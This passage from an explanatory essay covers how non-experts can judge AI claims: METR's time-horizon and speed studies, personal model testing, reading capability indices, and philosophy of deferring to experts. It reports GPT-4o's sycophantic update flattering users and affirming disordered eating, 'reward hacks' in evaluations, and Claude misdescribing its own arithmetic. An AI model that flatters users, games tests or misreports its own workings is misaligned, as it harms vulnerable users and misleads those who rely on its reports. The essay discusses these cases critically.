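The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few programmers. METR's margin of error runs from 1.6% to 39% longer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with a different statistical method and gives a range from 0.2% shorter to 41.6% longer, so AI may have made no difference. But the programmers' estimate of a 20% saving is far outside both ranges, so they were badly wrong about how AI had affected their own work, even if it had not slowed them down.

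METR's follow-up in late 2025 gave a different result. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, according to *Counting the Bandages*. Only nine of them returned, and METR warned that how people and tasks came to be included may have distorted the result. If the gain is real, AI had become about as helpful as the programmers had wrongly thought it was a few months earlier, but that would not mean their judgement had improved.

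Experience does little to correct this kind of mistake, because a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. The programmer therefore lacks quick and clear feedback, which is Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found the same problem among ordinary users. Their three studies involved 2,691 people and small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. On average, people expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. They predicted their time without the chatbot well (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7) but underestimated their time with it (43.3 seconds, against an actual 86.2). On the easier tasks, the chatbot slowed them down by ten seconds, partly because they had to type or paste in the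 question.

Using the chatbot made people's judgement worse. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI were then more inclined to think AI would be faster for the next tasks, and chose it for 44.5% of them, compared with 27.7% for the others. This was a single short session, and people might learn more over several months. But the programmers in METR's study typically had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models and still misjudged how AI affected their speed.

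### Checks that have evidence behind them

The best-tested way for people to check their understanding is to write out how something works, as Rozenblit and Keil had participants do. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, repeated this check in three experiments with 831 people. Participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one, and then rated all six again. On average, their ratings fell, even for things they had not explained. For example, people who had struggled to explain a zipper also became less sure that they knew how snow forms.

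Explaining doesn't account for all of this fall. In the second and third experiments, ratings also fell among participants who copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. In the second experiment, their ratings fell about half as much as those of participants who had explained something. People may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Meyers and colleagues also suspect that the effect doesn't last long.

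Sloman reports in *Ignorance and the Community of Knowledge* that people felt they understood policies such as a national flat tax less well after explaining how the policies would work, but not after giving reasons for their opinions. Someone who believes that AI will soon put most accountants out of work could therefore try writing down each step between a better model and those job losses. Listing reasons for the belief would probably leave them as confident as before.

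The exercise is unlikely to change a person's opinions on its own. An early study suggested that explaining policies made people's political views more moderate, but Crawford and Ruscio (2021) failed to replicate this in three attempts. The exercise may, however, make people more willing to listen to experts. In an earlier experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved further towards the majority view when told that it came from economists than when told that it came from the public.

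People who get stuck explaining AI also need to know whether they lack knowledge that others have or whether nobody knows the answer. Rozenblit and Keil could show their participants an expert's explanation of a zipper, but nobody can give a complete explanation of why a frontier model wrote a particular sentence. Experts can explain how training sets a model's weights, though, so a person who gets stuck on that can fill the gap with an hour's reading.

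Learning a subject seems to help people judge their own performance more than trying harder to be accurate does. People in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated their scores even though they could earn money by judging them correctly. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, a group that practised with AI and received feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking predicted their test scores no more accurately than people who practised with AI alone. But according to *Knowing About Knowing*, people became much better at judging their own performance when Kruger and his colleague trained them in the skill being tested.

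Writing out an explanation can reveal gaps in a person's understanding, but it can also leave mistakes unnoticed. In the third experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who explained how a speedometer works felt on average that they understood it better afterwards. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could write that the question arrives, the computer finds the matching entry, and the entry appears on the screen. This is wrong but has no obvious gap, so writing it down would give them no reason to doubt it.

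## What can a non-expert find out at first hand?

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can test the idea in a minute. They can ask for a limerick about their aunt's tortoise, then ask again in a new conversation and get a different one. Few advanced technologies are so open to amateurs, since anyone with a phone can try a model that is close to the best in the world.

Non-experts do need to know which model they are trying. In a December 2023 remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, Ethan Mollick said that when he asked his audiences, almost everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4, which was much better. He suspected that this was why a minority thought AI was a huge deal and everyone else shrugged.

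### People who know the job

A model's makers can check whether its code runs, but a gardener can judge its advice on pruning an old pear tree more easily than they can. Mollick argues in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the best uses of AI will come from people who already do the work, partly because they see at once what is wrong with an answer. They can also experiment at almost no cost, a point he credits to his former adviser Eric von Hippel. A research laboratory has to pay for trial and error, but a person who does a task every day can try something new the next time.

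Mollick gives an example from teaching, which is his job. When he asked a model in one line to act as a tutor, it threw information at the student and asked what they thought they needed to know, which a good tutor would work out for themselves. His teaching experience let him name these faults and write longer instructions that corrected them. Google compared a model given a version of those instructions with one it had trained specially for education, and found that the two did about equally well on most measures.

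He also suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do but still fails at in one's own experiments. His example, which Willison (2024) quoted, was inventing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. Whenever a new model comes out, the owner of the list retries every task. This guards against the common mistake of watching AI fail once and keeping the same opinion of it for two years. The list is more useful if each entry includes the date and the exact request, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a later success came from a better model or from different wording. A second list, of tasks that a model does well, would show when performance gets worse, which companies don't always announce.

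### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't draw attention to it. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them and agree with whatever they said. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it started restoring the earlier version.

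OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an overly flattering version of its model got past the company's checks. The automated tests had good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' hunches, and later called this the wrong decision.

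Within days, ordinary users had spotted a fault that the tests had missed, though users had probably also helped to cause it. The update rewarded the model for answers that people marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that this weakened the reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but it is poor evidence that the answer was good for them. Users who read the conversations and described what was wrong gave much better evidence, but only OpenAI had the training records needed to look for the cause.

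### One claim, tested properly

Suppose a salesman tells the owner of a small firm that an AI model can check staff expense claims as well as a trained bookkeeper. The owner knows the firm's rules but nothing about AI. Mollick, quoted by Willison, has urged organisations to test claims like the salesman's themselves, because no one else is going to do it for them.

Before opening the chatbot, the owner writes down what will count as success. The model must flag every item that breaks the rules and none that the rules allow. If it makes one mistake, the claim fails. Another firm might choose a looser standard, but it should do so before seeing any answers. People who read a fluent answer before deciding what is good enough tend to be lenient, and people who use chatbots overrate the work they do with them.

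The owner picks 30 of last month's claims at random, removes the names, and works out the correct answers with an outside accountant. Recent private documents are best, because published examples and their answers may have been in the model's training data. METR keeps about 85% of its test tasks private, according to its 2026 note on its methods. The owner also keeps the answers out of any folder that the model can open. METR's staff check their results for "reward hacks", runs in which a model got the score without doing the task.

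The model then gets the rules and one claim at a time, each in a new conversation, and does every claim three times. Only the first run counts towards the score, since the firm would normally check a claim once. The other two runs show whether the answer stays the same. METR runs each of its tasks six times and finds that a model with a 50% success rate seldom has an even chance on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Repeats of the same claim therefore don't count as extra trials.

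The bookkeeper checks the same 30 claims without seeing the model's answers. Somebody types up both sets of answers in the same format, so that the accountant who marks them can't tell which set is the model's. The owner records the model's full name, the date, the exact instructions, and whether the model could use tools such as a calculator or web search.

It would be easy to lose patience after ten claims. Say the model has got nine of them right. If its true success rate is q, the chance of getting at least nine out of ten is

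10 × q⁹ × (1 − q) + q¹⁰

A model that is right only 70% of the time would still get at least nine out of ten claims right about 15% of the time. Even with a model that is right 99% of the time, there is about a 10% chance of at least one mistake in ten claims. The 95% confidence interval for nine right out of ten runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Getting 90 right out of 100 narrows it to about 82% to 95%.

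The owner finishes all 30 claims. The model gets 26 right and the bookkeeper gets 24. Both are right on the same 22 and wrong on the same two, so they differ on only six. The model is right on four of those and the bookkeeper on two. If they were equally good, each of the six would be like a coin toss, and the model would get four or more right about a third of the time (22/64), so the owner still doesn't know which is better.

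The owner does know that the model probably gets between 69% and 96% of such claims right. That is good enough for a first check, but not for approving payments unsupervised. The four failures are also worth reading. If they all involve foreign currency, the firm could test the model on new foreign-currency claims and, if the pattern holds, send such claims to the bookkeeper.

### What a personal test can't reach

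A non-expert who sees an AI handle expense claims well learns little about how it would handle payroll. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working on their own inside the company succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. Few outsiders would have guessed that launching was so much harder. METR's November tests also had uneven results. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

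Results also depend on how the tester asks. METR's staff first try a new model on a small, separate set of tasks, choose the software that gives the model its tools, and fix avoidable faults. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Someone who types a single sentence into a chatbot and gets a bad answer has learned only that this request failed, as Mollick's tutor did at first. A success is more informative here because it shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

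The public can't try models that AI companies haven't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the development of better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that these models are more powerful than the public ones. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had kept its usual pace apart from one jump, but Anthropic's internal models make that argument hard to maintain. The public learned this because METR had access to those models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) marks where its conclusions depend on evidence that Anthropic removed.

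A non-expert also can't rule out rare failures, since by the 3/n rule even 30 perfect results are consistent with a failure rate of 10%. They can't detect slow effects either, because a person who has talked to a flattering chatbot for a year can't compare themselves with the person they would have been without it. In its first statement about the flattering update, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

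### How to read METR's chart

For anything beyond their own work, people have to rely on other people's measurements. The best known is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete. People read much more than that into it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who use METR's chart of it to argue that human-level AI is close, worriers who use it to argue that disaster is close, and chief executives who have changed strategy in case AI can replace whole departments.

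The hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time a model can work alone, as many readers think. The model usually finishes several times faster. A set of 1,000 one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. Horizons can also differ greatly between kinds of work. One of the method's main developers wrote in January, in a list of its limitations from METR (2026), that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen had been 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

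Another mistake is to treat the number as exact. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% margin from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January list, it is unknown whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. For recent models, using other reasonable curves would also lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizon. A reader can therefore ignore the news that a new model has beaten the last one by 20%, but the long-run growth rate is much more certain than any single figure.

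A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a firm can give the model every job that takes less than four hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks for each range of lengths, but in March 2026 it had about 230 tasks in total.

### How to read Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. A test stops being useful for comparing new models once they all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore works out how hard each test is from the results of models that have taken several, and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. This lets readers compare models released years apart.

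An index value means nothing by itself because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15% better. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, the same gap would have looked like 67%. Small differences can still matter. According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch also publishes a chart that converts an index value into an expected score on each test, which gives a layperson a better idea of what a difference amounts to.

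The index doesn't show how good a model is at a particular job. A specialised model can get a low value and still be excellent in its own field, and a model tuned to do well on popular tests can get a value higher than its abilities justify. Epoch runs some tests itself, which limits the distortion from companies publishing only their best scores, but companies can still tune their models for the tests.

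Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, and compares the index to IQ. Claims about the speed of progress depend on equal steps. For example, Mowshowitz uses this index to describe the doubling of Anthropic's pace. If a point near the top is worth more or less than a point lower down, the models' abilities may not be improving twice as fast, even though their scores are. This doesn't matter for telling which of two models with widely separated scores is generally more capable.

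### Asking the model about itself

A non-expert can ask a model what it can do and how it does it, but its account may not match what happens inside it. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers compared one such account with what they could trace inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimated the approximate total and the other computed the last digit, 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

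That answer explained addition correctly but misdescribed what the model had done. A user who could see only that the total was correct would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The model had probably learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had developed its own way of doing them during training.

Models do sometimes report their inner states correctly. In an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A layperson can't tell these reports from invented ones, because both are worded with the same confidence, and even Anthropic relied too heavily on what Mythos 5 had written.

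A user can often test a model's explanation of what it did. If a model says that it ranked job applicants purely on experience, the user can swap the names on two applications and run the ranking again several times in new conversations. If the ranks move with the names, the explanation was false or incomplete. Otherwise it has passed one test, which doesn't prove it true. Abilities are easier to test, because the user can give the model the task instead of asking whether it could do it.

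### A few claims checked to the bottom

Holden Karnofsky thinks that 99% of what he believes rests on trust in other people, and he sees no alternative. Still, in *Minimal-trust investigations*, he recommends that people sometimes suspend that trust and study one narrow claim until they can keep up with the experts on it. In the early years of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, he did this with the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to save children from malaria. A respected review of the trials had concluded that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect.

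Karnofsky read the review and many of the trials. The latest had ended in 2001, and none had used the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. In some trials, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people were using the nets, which charities don't do. He also looked into the claim that malaria had fallen wherever charities distributed nets. At least some of the figures behind it were estimates based on the assumption that malaria would be lower where there were more nets. He still accepted the case for nets, though with more doubts than before. Most of the other charity claims he investigated turned out to have weaker support.

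He would like to try the same thing with AI, by building a model to reproduce some important experiment and seeing what happens when he changes the recipe. Few people have time for that, but he also describes a much quicker investigation, which is to look up whether somebody really said what others claim they said. He has been surprised by how often they didn't. This works well for AI because laboratories and evaluators publish so much online. For example, someone who reads that a model can work alone for 16 hours can go to METR's page and, in five minutes and without any statistics, find in the frequently asked questions that a time horizon doesn't mean this.

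Such checks help a non-expert learn whom to trust on everything else. Karnofsky studies a small part of a subject closely, looks for people who reason thoughtfully about that part and respond to objections, and then gives their word more weight on the rest. He doesn't require them to agree with him, because he may have misunderstood the part he studied.

A handful of checks will usually expose a careless source. Suppose a commentator misdescribes three in ten of the documents they cite. A reader who checks five citations at random has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of catching at least one error. If the commentator misdescribes only one in twenty, the chance drops to 23%, so five clean checks don't prove that someone is reliable. The checks also cover only how accurately someone reports their sources. A writer can report METR's figures perfectly and still be unable to predict how AI will affect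 the economy.

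## How should a non-expert combine deference with their own judgement?

A non-expert will eventually disagree with a specialist they have good reason to trust. For example, a ward nurse who has watched an AI model mishandle the staff rota all spring may hear a respected researcher predict that AI will handle all of a hospital's paperwork within two years. She can replace her own opinion with the researcher's, or she can give weight to both. Philosophers disagree about which she should do, and Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* surveys their positions.

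### Replacing reasons or adding to them

On Linda Zagzebski's view, the nurse should replace her own reasons with the researcher's word. Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Raz called a reason preemptive if it replaces a person's other reasons, so philosophers call this view preemption. For example, two neighbours who ask an arbitrator to settle a quarrel over a fence defeat the purpose of arbitration if they then each act on their own opinion.

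The best argument for preemption is that people are bad at giving their own opinions a small weight. An ideal reasoner could give the expert's opinion nearly all the weight and her own a little, but real people are overconfident and tend to give their own much more. If the right weight is close to zero, a person will probably have more true beliefs by making it zero, as preemption requires. Michael Huemer concludes that on disputed public questions, ordinary people should not try to evaluate the evidence for themselves.

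Jennifer Lackey, who treats experts as advisers, would have the nurse count both, which philosophers call the total evidence view. She objects to preemption because an expert may say something absurd. Worsnip thinks this objection is strong when applied to a single expert but weaker when applied to a consensus, because it is hard to imagine nearly all the genuine experts in a field agreeing on something absurd. If they did, the layperson might well be wrong, because scientific truths can be very counterintuitive.

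Worsnip also finds preemption plausible where a layperson is incompetent, not just less competent than the expert. An untrained person who works through raw climate data has made a mistake even if they happen to reach the right answer, and it isn't irrational to ignore evidence one can't interpret. A model's weights are evidence of this kind for almost everybody. The rota is different because the nurse can judge it better than the researcher can.

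Many questions about AI have no clear authority, so a preemptionist has nothing to replace her own reasons with. She can't pick the experts she already agrees with. Huemer's answer is to suspend judgement, because if people who have spent their careers on a question can't settle it, the evidence must be hard to interpret, and an amateur is even less likely to interpret it correctly. On the total evidence view, experts who contradict each other may roughly cancel out, which leaves a person with her earlier belief and a good reason to be less sure of it. On either view, a layperson can't be confident about when AI will outperform people at everything. But a voter can't always wait until she knows, and suspending judgement doesn't help her decide how to vote.

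### What one specialist's word is worth

Suppose a non-expert gives a 20% chance to the claim that by next Christmas an AI model will be able to keep a small shop's books unsupervised. Then a specialist asserts it. A competent specialist would assert such a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability is now

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

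Out of 100 claims like this one, 20 are true, and the specialist asserts 16 of them. The other 80 are false, and the specialist asserts 16 of those as well. So half of the claims the specialist asserts are true.

A specialist who does no better than a coin asserts half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so the probability stays at 20%. Usually the listener doesn't know which kind of specialist is speaking. If the two kinds are equally likely, the chance of hearing the assertion is 65% if the claim is true (the average of 80% and 50%) and 35% if it is false. The probability becomes

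(0.2 × 0.65) / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.13 / 0.41 ≈ 32%

Doubting the specialist's expertise is therefore a reason to defer less, but not to stop deferring. Even if only one specialist in ten is competent, the probability rises a little, to 22%. To ignore AI specialists completely, a person would have to be sure that the specialists do no better than chance, and the lack of a consensus doesn't prove that.

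The answer is 32%, not the 35% halfway between 20% and 50%, because the assertion is also evidence about the specialist. A competent specialist would assert only 32 of the 100 claims and a coin-tosser would assert 50, so the chance that this specialist is competent drops from 50% to 39%. The effect is much stronger for a claim that competent people almost never make, which is why the patient in Zagzebski's example can reasonably stop trusting a doctor who tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour.

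A strict preemptionist who regarded the specialist as an authority would set aside the listener's initial 20% estimate. Starting instead from 50%, as someone with no opinion either way would, the same calculation gives 80%. Whether this is an improvement depends on where the 20% came from. If the listener had counted similar predictions and found that one in five came true, ignoring the count would make them 80% sure of claims that are true only half the time. If the 20% was just a feeling that the claim sounded far-fetched, they lose little by dropping it.

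An adviser can also be competent but want something different from the listener. In an example from *Should one trust experts?*, a doctor is right 90% of the time and shares the patient's interests on 80% of occasions. The patient should then defer only if their own competence is below 74%. If there are two options, the advice serves the patient when the doctor is right and their interests agree, or when the doctor is wrong and their interests conflict:

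0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

For an equally competent adviser at an AI company who shares the public's interests only 60% of the time, the figure would be 58%. Many laypeople would still do worse on a technical question.

### When the adviser is an AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, roughly sources that are in a much better position than the user to know about a subject and can help the user learn about it. Some philosophers disagree because they think an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange replies that some AI systems already seem to do an authority's job, so a definition that excludes them must be flawed.

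He doesn't think users should let such a system replace their own reasons, although its accuracy makes this tempting. People who see a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already taken everything they know into account. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or express doubt, but an AI system may give no such warning. And if a doctor abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis, she has no other reasoning to replace it.

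Lange proposes that users defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

He calls this a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to preemption with exceptions, because the user defers whenever none of the four applies.

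Lange thinks few current systems meet his requirements. Narrow systems that read medical scans can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical trials. Frontier models have become much more capable since he wrote, but they still need validation. Nobody has validated a chatbot's opinion on whether AI will escape human control, a question on which specialists disagree. Lange mentions freedom from economic pressure as an attraction of AI authorities, but a chatbot's maker has a large stake in what people believe about AI. A chatbot can still help someone find out what specialists have said, as long as they read the documents themselves.

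### How much one's own opinion should count

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, defends epistemic modesty, an extreme form of deference in which people believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would believe. In a public debate (Lewis and Habryka, 2018), he said that his own impression of a question should count no more than any other equally well-informed person's. The impression of someone who knows less than the experts should count for almost nothing. He has argued elsewhere that a person who can see an atomic clock learns nothing more about the time by looking at a sundial.

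Lewis also warns against counting one's own opinion twice. Someone does this when they average the opinions of ten equally informed people, including their own, and then move the result back towards their own. He reasonably asks people who dismiss a whole profession as biased whether they are any better themselves. Economists may let their politics affect their conclusions, but amateurs do too, and amateurs know less about economics.

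A modest person can still think for themselves. Lewis distinguishes how likely a claim looks "by my lights" from how likely it looks all things considered, including other people's opinions, and suggests telling others the first estimate. If everyone reported only the second, anyone who combined the reports would count some opinions several times.

Oliver Habryka agreed with much of this in principle but thought that people who tried it naively would get into trouble. They first have to decide who the experts are. Lewis himself gave the example of whether God exists. Most people worldwide say yes and most philosophers say no, but philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, mostly say yes. He admitted that someone could choose the group that gives the answer they want. Someone could do the same with AI, because superforecasters, academics and laboratory staff would each have a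 different consensus. Habryka also asked when a person becomes the expert. Someone who has studied a narrow question longer than anyone else will make bad decisions if they keep looking for someone to defer to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects modesty, the view that people shouldn't rely on their own judgement about when to defer. He once asked someone who seemed to hold this view why they didn't believe in God, as most of humanity does, and they answered "just no". Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can say this is already using their own judgement about when to defer. Modest people often object that any crackpot could claim to reason better than everyone else. He replies that no rule will stop crackpots, and that a rule designed to stop them will mislead other people. For example, dreamers often believe they are awake. If awake people could consider only that belief, and not how different being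 awake is, they would have to accept about a one-in-three chance that they are asleep.

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort already spent. His colleague Anna Salamon had wanted to try improvising a session instead. The script failed badly, and since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. Public reputation would not have helped him decide whose judgement to trust, because his was more impressive than hers at the time.

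It seems reasonable for people to use detailed evidence about their own reliability, but most laypeople have none about their ability to forecast AI. The nurse has years of evidence that she can judge a rota but none that she can predict what AI will do in two years, so she should trust herself on the rota and be modest about the forecast. Yudkowsky also has something to gain from his argument, because a modest person could not be nearly as confident as he is that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

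People defer on most questions because nobody has time to become an expert on all of them. *The problem of graceful deference*, a post from November 2025, argues that people do harm when they hide this deference. Its author was working on decision theory in 2016 and, when asked why, would give a long technical justification. The author now wishes the answer had been "mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". Many people in AI safety deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and the author thinks the field consequently put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build human-level AI. If they had said whom they were deferring to, critics could have examined Yudkowsky's reasons instead of arguing with an apparent consensus.

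In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on its strategy first, and that some of Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time. This is a fair criticism of professionals, but a layperson can't become an expert on every question that matters to them.

A follow-up post, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, suggests that people separate what they have worked out themselves from what they have borrowed. For example, someone who hasn't tried to align AI could say so, and add that all the experts whose writing makes sense to them think it is hard, rather than just saying that it is hard. The listener then knows that believing the claim partly means trusting the speaker's taste in experts. It also helps if the speaker says what would make them stop deferring, such as proof that the expert's earlier arguments were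 often wrong.

### Doing one's own research

People who distrust experts often tell others to "do your own research". In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), a philosopher and two psychologists, tried to find out where the slogan came from. They asked people who knew the history, then also looked for themselves. The earliest source they know of is Milton William Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who believed that a secret world government would help aliens to enslave humanity. Cooper told people to "believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". The idea also has older, more respectable sources, including the motto of the Royal Society, which means "take nobody's word for it".

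People often use the slogan in arguments to avoid giving evidence, leaving the listener to look for it. But those who like the slogan also say they value independence and checking facts, which are good values. Ballantyne and colleagues suspect that some people hear criticism of the slogan as an attack on these values and become more attached to it.

According to Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, many conspiracy theorists do a lot of research, though critics often assume they believe whatever they read online. Some groups that opposed mask rules during the pandemic banned links to outsiders' interpretations of the data and held tutorials on how to analyse the figures for each county. Levy thinks this kind of research is how such people go wrong, because only someone with very specific expertise can weigh the evidence properly. Even an expert on one branch of neuroscience may be unable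 to judge claims in another. An amateur who reads widely will come across plausible falsehoods and have no way to rule them out.

A little knowledge can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) found that beginners start out humble, but after a little experience their confidence outpaces their performance. Star Tribune's *Skeptics say, 'Do your own research.' It's not that simple* (2022) warns that novices often end up more misled than informed.

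Levy recommends that laypeople do "shallow research", which means reading reliable sources written for non-experts, mainly to find out whom to believe. He thinks they can also go deeper to understand *why* something is true, as long as they give little weight to anything they find that seems to contradict the experts. He calls this engaging with the evidence "dogmatically".

Levy's advice is meant for subjects on which experts know a great deal. Someone who reads about how companies train models and concludes that programmers type in the answers should assume they have misunderstood. Nobody can be dogmatic in this way about when transformative AI will arrive, because there is no settled expert view. A layperson who reads both sides has no settled knowledge to lose, though they may still become overconfident. Levy's warning also applies less to someone who tests a model on their own work,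 because they are judging something they know well.

Some outsiders may even have a duty to get involved when a problem is new. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields should defer on most scientific questions, but that getting involved in ways that would be irresponsible on vaccination might be obligatory on the coronavirus. AI is also a new problem, and teachers, accountants and nurses know things about its effects on their work that its developers don't.

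### Acting before the experts agree

Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive, and he asked whether people should wait for one before they act. He sympathises with sceptics who want to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. These sceptics find the idea that AI might soon transform the world too wild, and they suspect that people who think they live in the most important century are deluding themselves. They don't trust themselves to judge the arguments, and they are uneasy that the people discussing them are few and mostly similar to each other.

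Karnofsky has felt all of this, and he agrees that the group was too small and insular. But he gives three reasons not to wait. The first is that there may not be time. If greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently, and climate science didn't exist yet, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions.

His second reason is that people find the flaws in an idea sooner if they take it seriously. He and his colleagues first took their arguments to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state them clearly enough for anyone to refute. So they wrote technical reports and asked outside experts to review them. The reviewers disagreed with some important points, but Karnofsky saw no case in which a report contradicted a clear consensus. If some people could refute the argument but find it too silly to bother with, the best way to get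 their attention is to make the argument better known.

Finally, he argues that people who always insist on a consensus will never be among the first to act on anything important, and he would rather run some risk of deluding himself.

The second reason is good, but it supports publishing and debating an idea more than acting on it. The third would apply to any alarming theory that a person had looked into and couldn't refute, and many such theories are false. Acting early can also do harm that is hard to undo, for example if a government writes laws for the wrong danger. The lack of time is the strongest reason, but its strength depends on how soon the harm could come and how soon people will learn more.

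Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do 100 units of harm unless someone first takes a precaution that costs 5 units. Acting now costs 5. Waiting a year costs nothing if the danger isn't real, assuming that everyone will know by then. If it is real, there is some chance x that the harm comes during the year, and otherwise people can still take the precaution. The expected cost of waiting is

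0.1 × (100x + 5(1 − x))

If x is 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 2.4, which is lower than from acting now. If x is 60%, it is 6.2, which is higher. The two options are equal when x is about 47%. But if nobody knows any more after a year, people have taken the risk of waiting without any benefit. Sceptics who want to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and by when. People can learn a lot in a year about what AI models can do, but they may learn much less about whether a superintelligent AI would stay under control. Two groups argued about that question for eight weeks in 2023, and the views of both barely changed.

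### Facts and values

Even if experts agreed on the size of a risk, they could not settle how much risk is acceptable. Worsnip gives the example of an economist who knows which policies would make a country richest but has no special knowledge of whether the country should care more about wealth or equality. Experts who claim authority over such questions may make people resent and distrust them.

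Philosophers disagree about deference on purely moral questions, which remain even when people know all the facts. Some think deferring can be right, others think it generally isn't, and some doubt that moral experts exist. Either way, an engineer who estimates a 2% chance of disaster may deserve a good deal of deference on that number, but has no special authority on whether 2% is too high.

In her TED talk, Toner tells people not to be intimidated by AI or the people who build it. She complains that technologists sometimes act as though only people deep in the technical details are entitled to an opinion on what to do with AI. She also points out that experts don't agree on what intelligence is, whereas everyone knew what it meant to fly before the Wright brothers knew how to build a plane. CSET summarises her view as a belief that everyone has a role in deciding the technology's future.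 This is good advice about what society should do with AI, but it gives a layperson no reason to argue with an engineer about how a model's weights are set.

Juries already divide questions this way. A scientist can tell them how often a laboratory test gives a false match, but the jurors decide whether the remaining doubt is reasonable.

Worsnip also describes some dangers of too much deference. A state might convince all its citizens that everything it does is wise and just, and then hold free elections. People would vote sincerely, but their votes would not really express their own values. Mistakes also last longer when nobody challenges accepted views, and people who always defer may never learn to weigh evidence. These are good reasons for a society to want some people to refuse to defer, but refusing doesn't make any one of them more likely to be right.

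### Should a government slow AI development?

Nobody is an expert on everything this question involves, so it helps to split it up.

| Part of the question | What to rely on |
|---|---|
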